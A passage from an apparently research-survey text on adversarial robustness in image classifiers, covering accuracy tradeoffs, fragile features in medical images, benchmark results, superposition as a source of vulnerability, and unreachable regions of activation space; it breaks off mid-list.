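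- The 16 directions of greatest variance hold about 72%. A network could fit at least 99% of the training pictures but classified only about 43% of the test pictures correctly.

The flat directions of CIFAR-10 contain a lot of information about the class, so tilting the decision boundary somewhat towards them can make a network more accurate. A robust network can't use this information, because an attacker can easily change it. When Prach and Lampert combined the top 16 directions with all those after the first 512, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached 35% robust accuracy.

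The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can never change by more than its input does, which gives a provable lower bound on the network's robust accuracy. In experiments with these networks, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised this bound by about five percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

The same kind of network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set robustly, so a lack of capacity did not explain the low test results. Depending on the loss function, one architecture reached either a competitive standard accuracy of 93.2% or a guaranteed robust accuracy of 61.7%. Prach and Lampert note that a much larger training set might still need a larger network.

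Yang and colleagues also found that networks generalize poorly to new pictures after ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.84% of the unmodified training pictures correctly, but only 83.51% of the test pictures. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training pictures and 43.51% on test pictures.

Dropout switches off random units during training and often reduces overfitting. On SVHN without dropout, ordinary training had a standard accuracy of 95.85%, compared with 92.39% for a robust training method that balances performance on ordinary and attacked pictures. Adding dropout raised these to 96.66% and 95.19%. The gap narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5, so more than half of the original gap was not a necessary result of robustness.

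Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave another example, which Prach and Lampert also describe, in which adversarial training makes a regression model worse on new data. They argued that extra data can help even without human labels, because an ordinary network can label unmodified pictures accurately enough.

The sample-size argument and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues have different implications for unlimited data. In the dataset with the random rule, a learner that has seen every combination can be fully accurate and fully robust, but in the dataset with weak features, robustness lowers standard accuracy however many examples the learner sees.

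### Fragile features in medical images

Medical images are a useful test because small differences in texture can be real signs of disease. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same convolutional network on each of five datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images: an ordinary one, one that learned mainly from fragile features, and one with adversarial training. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes are much more common than others.

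They built the fragile-feature datasets the same way as D_rand, from correctly classified training images and with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on these images scored well above chance on ordinary test images from all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images (guessing would give 11%), and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%).

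Robust features can leak into datasets of this kind, so Mouton and colleagues go too far when they infer that these networks must have used non-robust features alone. A dataset built like D_det would have controlled for the leak.

For adversarial training, they used a loss function called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting a network's errors under attack into two parts. One part comes from inputs that it gets wrong without any attack, and the other from inputs that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

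$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the attack δ changes the network's predicted probabilities, and β weights this term. Mouton and colleagues set β to 5 and again used a budget of 4/255. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

| Dataset | Type of image | Without an attack | Under AutoAttack |
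|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue under a microscope | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scan | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slice | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

The ordinary networks had almost no accuracy under attack, but without an attack they were more accurate than the adversarially trained networks on every dataset. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on PathMNIST, where the ordinary networks reached 88.55%, and by 10.3 points on OctMNIST, where they reached 82.90%. The smallest loss was about 2 points. Raising the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy slightly further.

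The order reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images corrupted by changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The ordinary network's balanced accuracy fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained networks scored 45.78% and 60.90%. Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images from every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.

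Which network is more accurate for a hospital may therefore depend on whether its images match the training data. But the corruptions were artificial, and blur and noise disturb the same fine detail that adversarial training discourages a network from using. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other hospitals. They also did not include the corruptions in training, though doing so might have helped the ordinary networks. They used only small two-dimensional images and one type of convolutional network.

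The study also doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from giving up fragile features. Robust training needs more data than ordinary training, but both sets of networks had the same number of training images, so some of the loss may come from having too little data.

### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on spurious cues, patterns that go with a class in the training data but have nothing to do with the object itself. A grassy background, for example, often goes with cows. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained this with a linear model that predicts a number from several features. An attacker can always increase the size of the model's error by

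$$\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q$$

where θ is the list of weights and the norm q depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ2 attack, it is also the ℓ2 norm.

Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one are nearly equal in the training data. A model that uses only the genuine feature has weights (1, 0), with an ℓ2 norm of 1. A model that uses both equally has weights (0.5, 0.5) and makes almost the same predictions, but its norm is 0.71. An attacker has to split the perturbation budget between two features to attack the second model, so adversarial training favours it. When the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the genuine one, that model makes large errors.

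For an ℓ∞ attack, the norm of the weights is the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 for both models, so there is no such advantage. But if the spurious feature varies over a range three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the genuine feature. Using the spurious feature then makes the model harder to attack.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering each combination of two norms, two network sizes and five attack budgets. These networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially after training with ℓ2 attacks. They also lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, but on pictures with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their standard accuracy.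 The robustness gained on corrupted medical images therefore does not always appear, and it may not extend to changes in background or viewpoint.

### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the standard accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust network for each benchmark, and its last column gives the best ordinary result that Bunzel found. All four robust networks date from 2024 and use a method called MeanSparse.

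| Benchmark | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

RobustBench's top-ranked CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. This is lower than the 75.28% in the table, probably because the ranking also accounts for attacks stronger than AutoAttack.

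The best ordinary networks often have different designs or more training data than the robust ones, so the last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss in these comparisons was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 with the ℓ2 budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of them used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a closer comparison, using three sizes of the same transformer. They reached 80.36% to 82.65% on ImageNet after ordinary training and scored about ten points lower after adversarial training.

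The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% standard accuracy, about 25 points below the best ordinary network of that year. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, and the gap was about 14 points. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used no additional training data, so most of this progress must have come from better designs, larger networks and improved training. Among the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used, one with 44.5 million weights had 71.0% standard accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. Another, with 196.5 million weights, had 79.7% standard accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy, but its training recipe was also different.

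Synthetic images have played a larger part on CIFAR-10. A copy of the RobustBench table on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, lists a 2023 network trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, which had a standard accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained at the same budget in 2018, without such images, had 79.57% and 41.93%. The newer network is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that training on more synthetic data helps less when its quality is low.

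More data and computing power may not close the rest of the gap with present methods. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size and the amount and quality of data. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The robust accuracy their formulas predict levels off near 90%, which is about the human level. These predictions are extrapolated far beyond any network trained so far, and a better training method could change them.

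### Other reasons for a loss of accuracy

Adversarial training discourages fragile patterns, but it also changes several other things, each of which can affect accuracy even if no fragile pattern is necessary for high accuracy.

Adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which can raise or lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved standard accuracy on MNIST when they used only a few training images, and lowered it when they used the whole dataset. *RobustART* (2021) reports that light adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255, made transformers more accurate on ordinary images and convolutional networks less accurate. The images contained the same fragile patterns for both, so the difference must depend partly on the network's design and how it learns.

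Adversarial training also uses capacity. The network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each picture, which requires a more complicated boundary where pictures of different classes lie close together. A network of fixed size may also have to represent fewer features to keep them from interfering with one another. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that capacity was not the main limit on CIFAR-10, but this may not be true of ImageNet, where larger robust networks have been more accurate.

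The need for more data is the best supported of these explanations. The large gap between training and test accuracy shows that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly, and dropout recovered much of the lost standard accuracy on SVHN. Better generalisation should not have recovered so much if the loss came only from giving up fragile patterns, unless the network had learned robust patterns to replace them.

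Adversarial training could lower standard accuracy even if the bug hypothesis is true. Suppose all of a network's vulnerability lay in directions that carry no information about the class. The network would still have to learn to ignore thousands of those directions, which could use capacity and data that would otherwise improve its accuracy. Other methods may remove such bugs with less loss of accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for example, made networks more robust to small attacks without lowering their standard accuracy.

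Even if robustness did not reduce standard accuracy, that would not refute the feature hypothesis either. A network might rely heavily on the texture of a dog's nose after ordinary training, then learn to recognise the whole head during adversarial training and be just as accurate.

One way to separate these explanations would be to add input values that carry no information about the class and train a network to resist attacks on those values alone. Any loss of standard accuracy would come from the training method, because the network could still use every fragile pattern in the image. Comparing this loss with the loss from ordinary adversarial training would give a better estimate of how much accuracy the fragile patterns provide.

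## Vulnerability as a cost of packing features together

Making a network robust might also reduce its accuracy if attackers exploit superposition, the overlap between feature directions in a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 units has 512 dimensions, but photographs contain far more than 512 things worth detecting, such as wheels, fur and grass.

### How features share a layer

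Suppose a layer represents each feature i by a direction vᵢ of length one in its activation space. If feature i has strength aᵢ in an input, the layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can estimate the strength of feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ, which is called the readout:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from other features. The interference vanishes if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with d dimensions can have at most d such directions.

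*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent, which is called its sparsity. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

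Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.31. For directions that are not neighbours, it is −0.81. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, its two neighbours each have a readout of 0.31 although they are absent. The network can remove most of this error by subtracting a small amount from every readout, so that weak false signals also fall below zero, and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

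This works as long as few features are active together. If each of the five is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, 92% of inputs contain at most one. Problems arise when an absent feature has two active neighbours, because its readout is then 0.62. Two given features are present together in 1% of inputs.

### The worst case for evenly spread directions

An attacker can choose the combinations that ordinary inputs rarely contain. A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose n directions of length one are spread evenly over d dimensions, an arrangement that mathematicians call a unit-norm tight frame. The squared lengths of the directions add up to n, and each dimension has an equal share of n/d. It follows that for any feature j,

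$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2=\frac{n}{d}$$

Now let the attacker change the strength of each feature i by δᵢ, with a total ℓ2 size of at most ε. The readout of feature j changes by Σ δᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ). The best attack makes each δᵢ proportional to vᵢ·vⱼ, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

Without superposition, the same attacker could change the readout by only ε. The table gives the result for ε = 0.5, on a scale where a fully present feature has a strength of 1.

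| Features per dimension (n/d) | Largest change in the readout | Part due to a real change in the feature | Part due to interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 1.42 |

At five features per dimension, the attacker can make an absent feature look fully present while changing its real strength by only 0.22. In a layer with 2,560 features and 512 dimensions, each of the other features changes by about 0.009 on average. The attacker chooses the signs of these changes so that they all push the readout the same way. In an ordinary input with five other features at full strength, the overlaps partly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.09.

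This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real network. It leaves out the ReLU, which would block some of the interference. It also assumes the attacker can set every feature separately, but someone who changes pixels can reach only some combinations of features. Trained networks also don't spread their directions evenly.

### Between a bug and a feature

This weakness is like a bug in one respect. The attack relies on a combination of features that never occurs in natural data. The overlaps between features carry no information about the class, so a network is making an error when it treats faint traces of 2,000 unrelated features as a wheel.

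But a developer can't delete this error on its own, the way they could delete the useless weight of 99 in the two-point classifier. Removing all interference means making every pair of feature directions perpendicular, and d dimensions have room for only d such directions. A network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions would have to drop three features or add three dimensions. Removing the weakness, like removing a useful feature, takes away something that may help the network classify ordinary pictures.

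A network can become more robust without losing accuracy on new pictures if it drops features that only help it memorise mislabelled training pictures. But if all its features help it classify new pictures, it can't become more robust at the same width without losing accuracy.

### Whether crowding causes vulnerability

The first evidence came from *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Gradient attacks worked poorly on its networks, because most of the ReLUs were giving zero and hid the gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used whichever did the most damage, with a budget of 10% of the average input's length. As they made the features sparser, the networks packed in more of them and became over three times as vulnerable. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, estimated as

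$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared weights and m is the number of dimensions. The paper was cautious about adversarial examples in practice, because other theories could explain them without superposition.

Critics objected that doubling every weight quadruples the measure, even though in many classifiers it would not change any answer. The reply was that the toy networks cannot rescale their weights freely, because they use the same weights to compress and rebuild the features and have to reproduce each feature's actual strength. A stored feature's direction therefore has a length of about one. The paper also used a second measure that does not depend on scale, and its results broadly agreed with the first. The reply is convincing for these networks, but the objection still rules out using the formula for ordinary classifiers.

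A more serious objection was that the result showed only a correlation. A network with more features may be more vulnerable because an attacker has more features to exploit, whether or not they overlap. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment in 2025 with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. They found the same trend with a gradient attack, which they made workable by adding a little noise first, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Perhaps this is because activating one member of a pair only pushes the other's readout below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

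Gorton and Lewis call this a causal test because they set the sparsity themselves. But sparsity also changes the inputs on which they measure vulnerability. They argue that this change should hide the effect rather than exaggerate it, because when fewer features are active, more ReLUs are off, and those block the attack.

Stevinson and colleagues found a cleaner way to vary how tightly features are packed. Their networks received several numbers as evidence for each of k classes, passed all the evidence through m dimensions, and had to name the class with the largest total. The researchers could find the true class by addition, so they recalculated it after every attack and counted only attacks that fooled the network without changing the true class. With one dimension per class (m = k), none of 1,000 attempts produced such an attack.

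The table gives robust accuracy at an attack size of 0.2, with results from an independent replication. The replicators trained for longer and used a stronger attack than the released code did.

| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions, original | Two dimensions, replication | Five dimensions, original | Five dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
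| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy fell with crowding in every column. The table also helps answer the objection about the number of features. Eight classes in two dimensions gave a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%. The number of classes is similar in each comparison, so most of the difference must come from the width. Stevinson and colleagues also suggest that a wider network is more robust at the same level of crowding, but the replication results do not consistently support this.

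Another experiment forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the hypothesis predicts.

One of their best-known results is weaker evidence than it looks. They proved that the best way to raise class b's score relative to class a's is to change the input along

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

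where W_e is the weights that compress the input, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. PGD attacks nearly matched this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But the network is linear, so this direction is simply the gradient that PGD follows. The replicators found the same match with one dimension per class, when the attacks failed. The match confirms the formula without showing that interference makes attacks succeed.

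These experiments support the claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that weakness may not be superposition. The two-point classifier has two inputs and no hidden layer where features could be packed together, yet a change of just over 0.01 fools it.

### What adversarial training does to the packing

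If crowding causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the crowding. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this briefly and found that the training did reduce crowding, but the training attacks had to be as large as 80% of the input's length to remove superposition entirely.

Gorton and Lewis tested this more fully by training toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between different features as the robust one. Both networks had the same kind of data, so this comparison avoids the problem with varying sparsity. Robust networks were also often more robust than expected from how crowded their features were. They conjecture that some arrangements of the same number of features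 are safer than others.

The feature hypothesis can also explain a fall in crowding, because a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to store. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) builds this into a toy dataset of 100 features, with 30 multiplied by 6 and called robust, and the other 70 multiplied by 0.2 and called non-robust. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. An ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

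Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features and that superposition falls as a result. His example shows that the two accounts can describe the same change, but its outcome was close to inevitable. At the sparsest level, the attack budget is about 0.9 and a non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker could erase or fake such a feature with a fraction of the budget. Dropping the feature adds at most 0.04 to the network's squared error, compared with up to 36 for a robust one.

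*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training does not always reduce crowding. Its measure relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a longer list of candidate features, of which only a few are active at a time. If pᵢ is candidate i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

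This count equals 100 if 100 candidates are equally active, and 1 if a single candidate accounts for all the activity. As networks became more robust, the count could rise on simple tasks when the network had spare capacity, but it fell when the task was complex or the network was small. A robust network may therefore use spare dimensions for additional features instead of leaving them empty. This contradicts the prediction that robustness always means fewer features, though the count is only as reliable as the autoencoder used to produce it.

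### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18s that had been trained on ImageNet to resist ℓ2 attacks of size 0, 1, 3 or 5. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation.

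Other explanations are possible. For example, the activations of robust networks might vary in simpler ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how their features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested for such confounds and concludes that the role of superposition in general deep networks is unresolved.

Attacks also activated more of the autoencoders' features, as would be expected if attacks work through interference. In the last group of layers, an average of 126 features were active for a clean picture and 351 after a PGD attack. The simpler fast gradient sign method raised the number only to 128. This result is also ambiguous, because the researchers trained the autoencoders on ordinary pictures. An autoencoder may use many features to rebuild unfamiliar activations even if the attack did not work by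 combining those features.

Stevinson and colleagues directly changed how crowded one layer was by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes moved each class's score. They compared these shifts with the overlaps between the class directions, leaving out the original class and the one the attack produced.

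| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between attack and overlaps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the claim that overlaps affect what an attack does to the other classes, but part of the effect follows from using only two dimensions. All ten scores then depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that raises one score has to move the others in nearly fixed proportions.

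The last column is a problem for the hypothesis. In the toy task, giving every class its own dimension stopped the attacks. Here it raised robust accuracy by only about two percentage points, and the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a general effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose with the width while robust accuracy barely changed. That is reasonable, but the same figures indicate that crowding in the last layer was not what made these networks vulnerable. Crowding in earlier layers might have made them vulnerable, but this experiment did not change it.

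They also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions along which the activations varied then fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities in this way. The correlation alone does not show that the networks became easier to fool. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, stronger regularisation made attacks harder.

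Critics have also pointed to the shape of robust networks. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 image classifiers of different shapes. For the same computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, the superposition hypothesis seems to predict the opposite.

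One reply is that a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so a narrow layer need not be more crowded. The critics answered that a narrow layer still has to pack more into each unit if it carries the same information about the picture. Width alone can't settle this, because the number of features in each layer is unknown. Huang and colleagues also trained every network adversarially, so they found which shapes benefit most from that training, not which are most vulnerable without it. They mention earlier studies that disagree about whether width improves robustness. Their result counts against the simple rule that narrower networks are less robust, but it is weak evidence against superposition.

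Larger language models may pack features as densely as smaller ones, because they still have many rare concepts to learn. Stevinson and colleagues note that researchers have needed larger sparse autoencoders for larger models, which fits this view. In the tight-frame calculation, doubling both n and d leaves the attacker's advantage unchanged.

### Another reading of transfer and relabelled pictures

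If similar training leads to similar overlaps, superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy task by changing which classes tended to appear together. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks arranged their directions differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they linked the classes in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When they placed the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, nearly every run produced the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

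The replicators found the same trend but disagreed with Stevinson and colleagues about how the arrangement forms. Stevinson and colleagues think that when features often occur together, networks place them at right angles to keep them from interfering. The replicators saw this only when the layer was wide enough. In narrower layers, the paired features moved towards each other until they shared a direction.

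Shared overlaps are therefore enough to make attacks transfer, even when no class has any evidence that is more fragile than the rest. The explanation also covers attacks that don't transfer, such as Nakkiran's, because two networks may arrange some of their features differently, but this flexibility makes the explanation harder to refute. A possible test would use the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned to nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on a much larger dataset. The class directions of these networks were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random between runs, so attacks that depend on overlaps in that layer should transfer less well between them.

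Gorton and Lewis think attacks combine pieces of useful computations. If they are right, the tight-frame example also shows how networks might learn from mislabelled, attacked pictures. An attack that makes a dog look like a frog to the network raises the real frog feature by 0.22 and changes each of the others by about 0.009. Because the frog feature changes much more than the others, a new network could learn from it even if its own directions overlapped differently.

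Like Goh's leaked robust features, this explains the results with random labels better than those with shifted labels. With shifted labels, the frog feature is about 1 in the real frogs, which are labelled "horse", and only 0.22 in pictures labelled "frog", so a network that learned from it would call ordinary frogs horses. Networks trained on shifted labels still recognised frogs, so the perturbations must also contain useful non-robust features, which are useful patterns faint enough for an attacker to reverse.

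Superposition could still be the main reason the original attack succeeded. In the tight-frame example, 80% of the change in the readout came from interference and 20% from a real change in the feature. A perturbation might contain enough of a fragile pattern for a new network to learn from, yet fool the original network mostly through interference.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to rearrange the features inside an image classifier without changing the features or the data. If the fragile patterns are the cause, the attacks should still work. Gorton and Lewis say there is no method yet for controlling superposition in real models, so researchers have run this kind of test only on toy networks.

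## What a hidden region of activation space is

Training a network against attacks changes how it responds to the activations that the training inputs produce. A layer's activation space also contains points that none of those inputs produce, and the network may remain fragile there without any test showing it. How much this fragility matters depends on what could push the activations to those points.

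### Four sets of activations

The table sorts a layer's activations by what produces them.

| What produces the activations | Example | Effect of a weakness there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | An unmodified photograph of a dog | The network makes ordinary mistakes, which lower its standard accuracy |
| Attacks used in training | The photograph after PGD with a budget of 8/255 | The training loss rises, so training works against the weakness |
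| Any permitted input | The photograph after a change that PGD failed to find | An attacker can exploit the weakness, although tests do not show it |
| No input at all | Values that an experimenter writes into the layer | Only someone who can change the network's activations or weights can exploit it |

A hidden region is a part of activation space that neither ordinary data nor the attacks used in training and testing reach. An attacker may still be able to reach some of it with an unusual input. The permitted inputs depend on the setting. A robustness test may allow changes of only 8/255, while a public website may accept any image file.

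Some activations are unreachable because the layer cannot produce them from any input. A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a layer which multiplies its input by a non-invertible matrix is not surjective. For example, a 2×2 matrix of ones turns any two numbers into two copies of their sum, so it can never output (1, 0).

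Finding the exact set of activations that a whole network can reach is usually too hard. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) approximates this set layer by layer, either with a larger set that contains every reachable point or with a smaller one that contains only reachable points. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses a larger set to prove robustness. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set, no permitted change to the picture can fool the network. Otherwise, the result may be a false alarm, because the failure may occur only at activations that no permitted change can produce.

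### A unit that no input can activate

In the two-point classifier, an attacker could exploit a useless input with a weight of 99. A similar weakness can exist inside a network where no input can reach it. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and q. The label is the sign of x, which is +1 or −1, and q is 0 in all ordinary data. The network computes

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0\cdot q,\qquad \text{score}=h_1+99\,h_2$$

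The hidden unit h₂ is 0 for every input, so the score always equals x. An attacker who can change only the inputs must move x by more than 1 to flip the answer. But an experimenter who edits the activations can flip a score of +1 by lowering h₂ by just over 1/99.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction dormant if it has almost no effect at the values that occur in the data but can change the output at other values. In their example, a network has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second activation plus the third, so the output equals x.

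They edit this network by activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one input into the activations for another. For x = 1, replacing the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from x = −1 gives (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −1, as it would be for x = −1, but no input could have produced these activations. An edit can therefore leave the reachable set even when it only combines parts of activations from real inputs.

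### Why the size of an edit needs a scale

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that the hidden layers of adversarially trained image classifiers remain highly vulnerable. The meaning of such a result depends on how the experimenter measures the size of an edit to the hidden activations. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = x, and a score equal to h. Dividing the unit's value by 100 and multiplying its output weight by 100 leaves the score unchanged for every input. But if flipping the answer used to take an edit of size 1 to the hidden unit, it now takes an edit of only 0.01, so the network looks 100 times more fragile.

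To avoid this problem, an experimenter can compare the edit with the distances between ordinary activations. Engstrom and colleagues used such a comparison in 2019 to measure a layer's robustness to changes in the input:

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\|f(x)-f(z)\|_2\big]}$$

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for a random input x, δ is a change to that input no larger than a small limit ε, and z is a second random input. The numerator is how far an attacker can move the activations, and the denominator is the average distance between the activations of two random inputs. A lower ratio means a more robust layer. Engstrom and colleagues found that the first few layers of two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although the two networks' predictions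 were not much more robust than those of ordinary ResNets.

The table shows both measures for the small networks, for an attacker who can change each input by 0.1. The inputs +1 and −1 are equally common, so two random inputs differ by 1 on average.

| Network | Smallest edit that flips the answer | Average distance between activations | Edit divided by distance | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
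| The same unit, rescaled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| With the extra unit h₂ | 0.0101 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.1 |

Dividing the edit by the distance shows that rescaling changes nothing and that the extra unit is a real weakness. R is the same for all three networks because it depends only on activations that inputs produce, so it can't detect a weakness in an unreachable region.

Even the normalised edit depends on how h₂ is scaled. If someone divides only h₂ by 100 and gives it an output weight of 9,900, the smallest edit becomes 100 times smaller, but the average distance stays at 1 because h₂ is zero for every input. Ordinary data provide no natural scale for a direction in which they never vary. The number in the table therefore shows that a weakness exists, but does not measure how likely anything is to trigger it.

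### What training leaves outside its search

The claim that robustness training may move a weakness into a hidden region is an inference from several separate results. No published work appears to set out the whole argument, which rests on three premises:

1. Adversarial training measures the loss only on its training inputs and the attacked versions that it finds. It therefore directly constrains only the activations that these inputs produce.
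2. Standard accuracy depends only on the activations that ordinary inputs produce.
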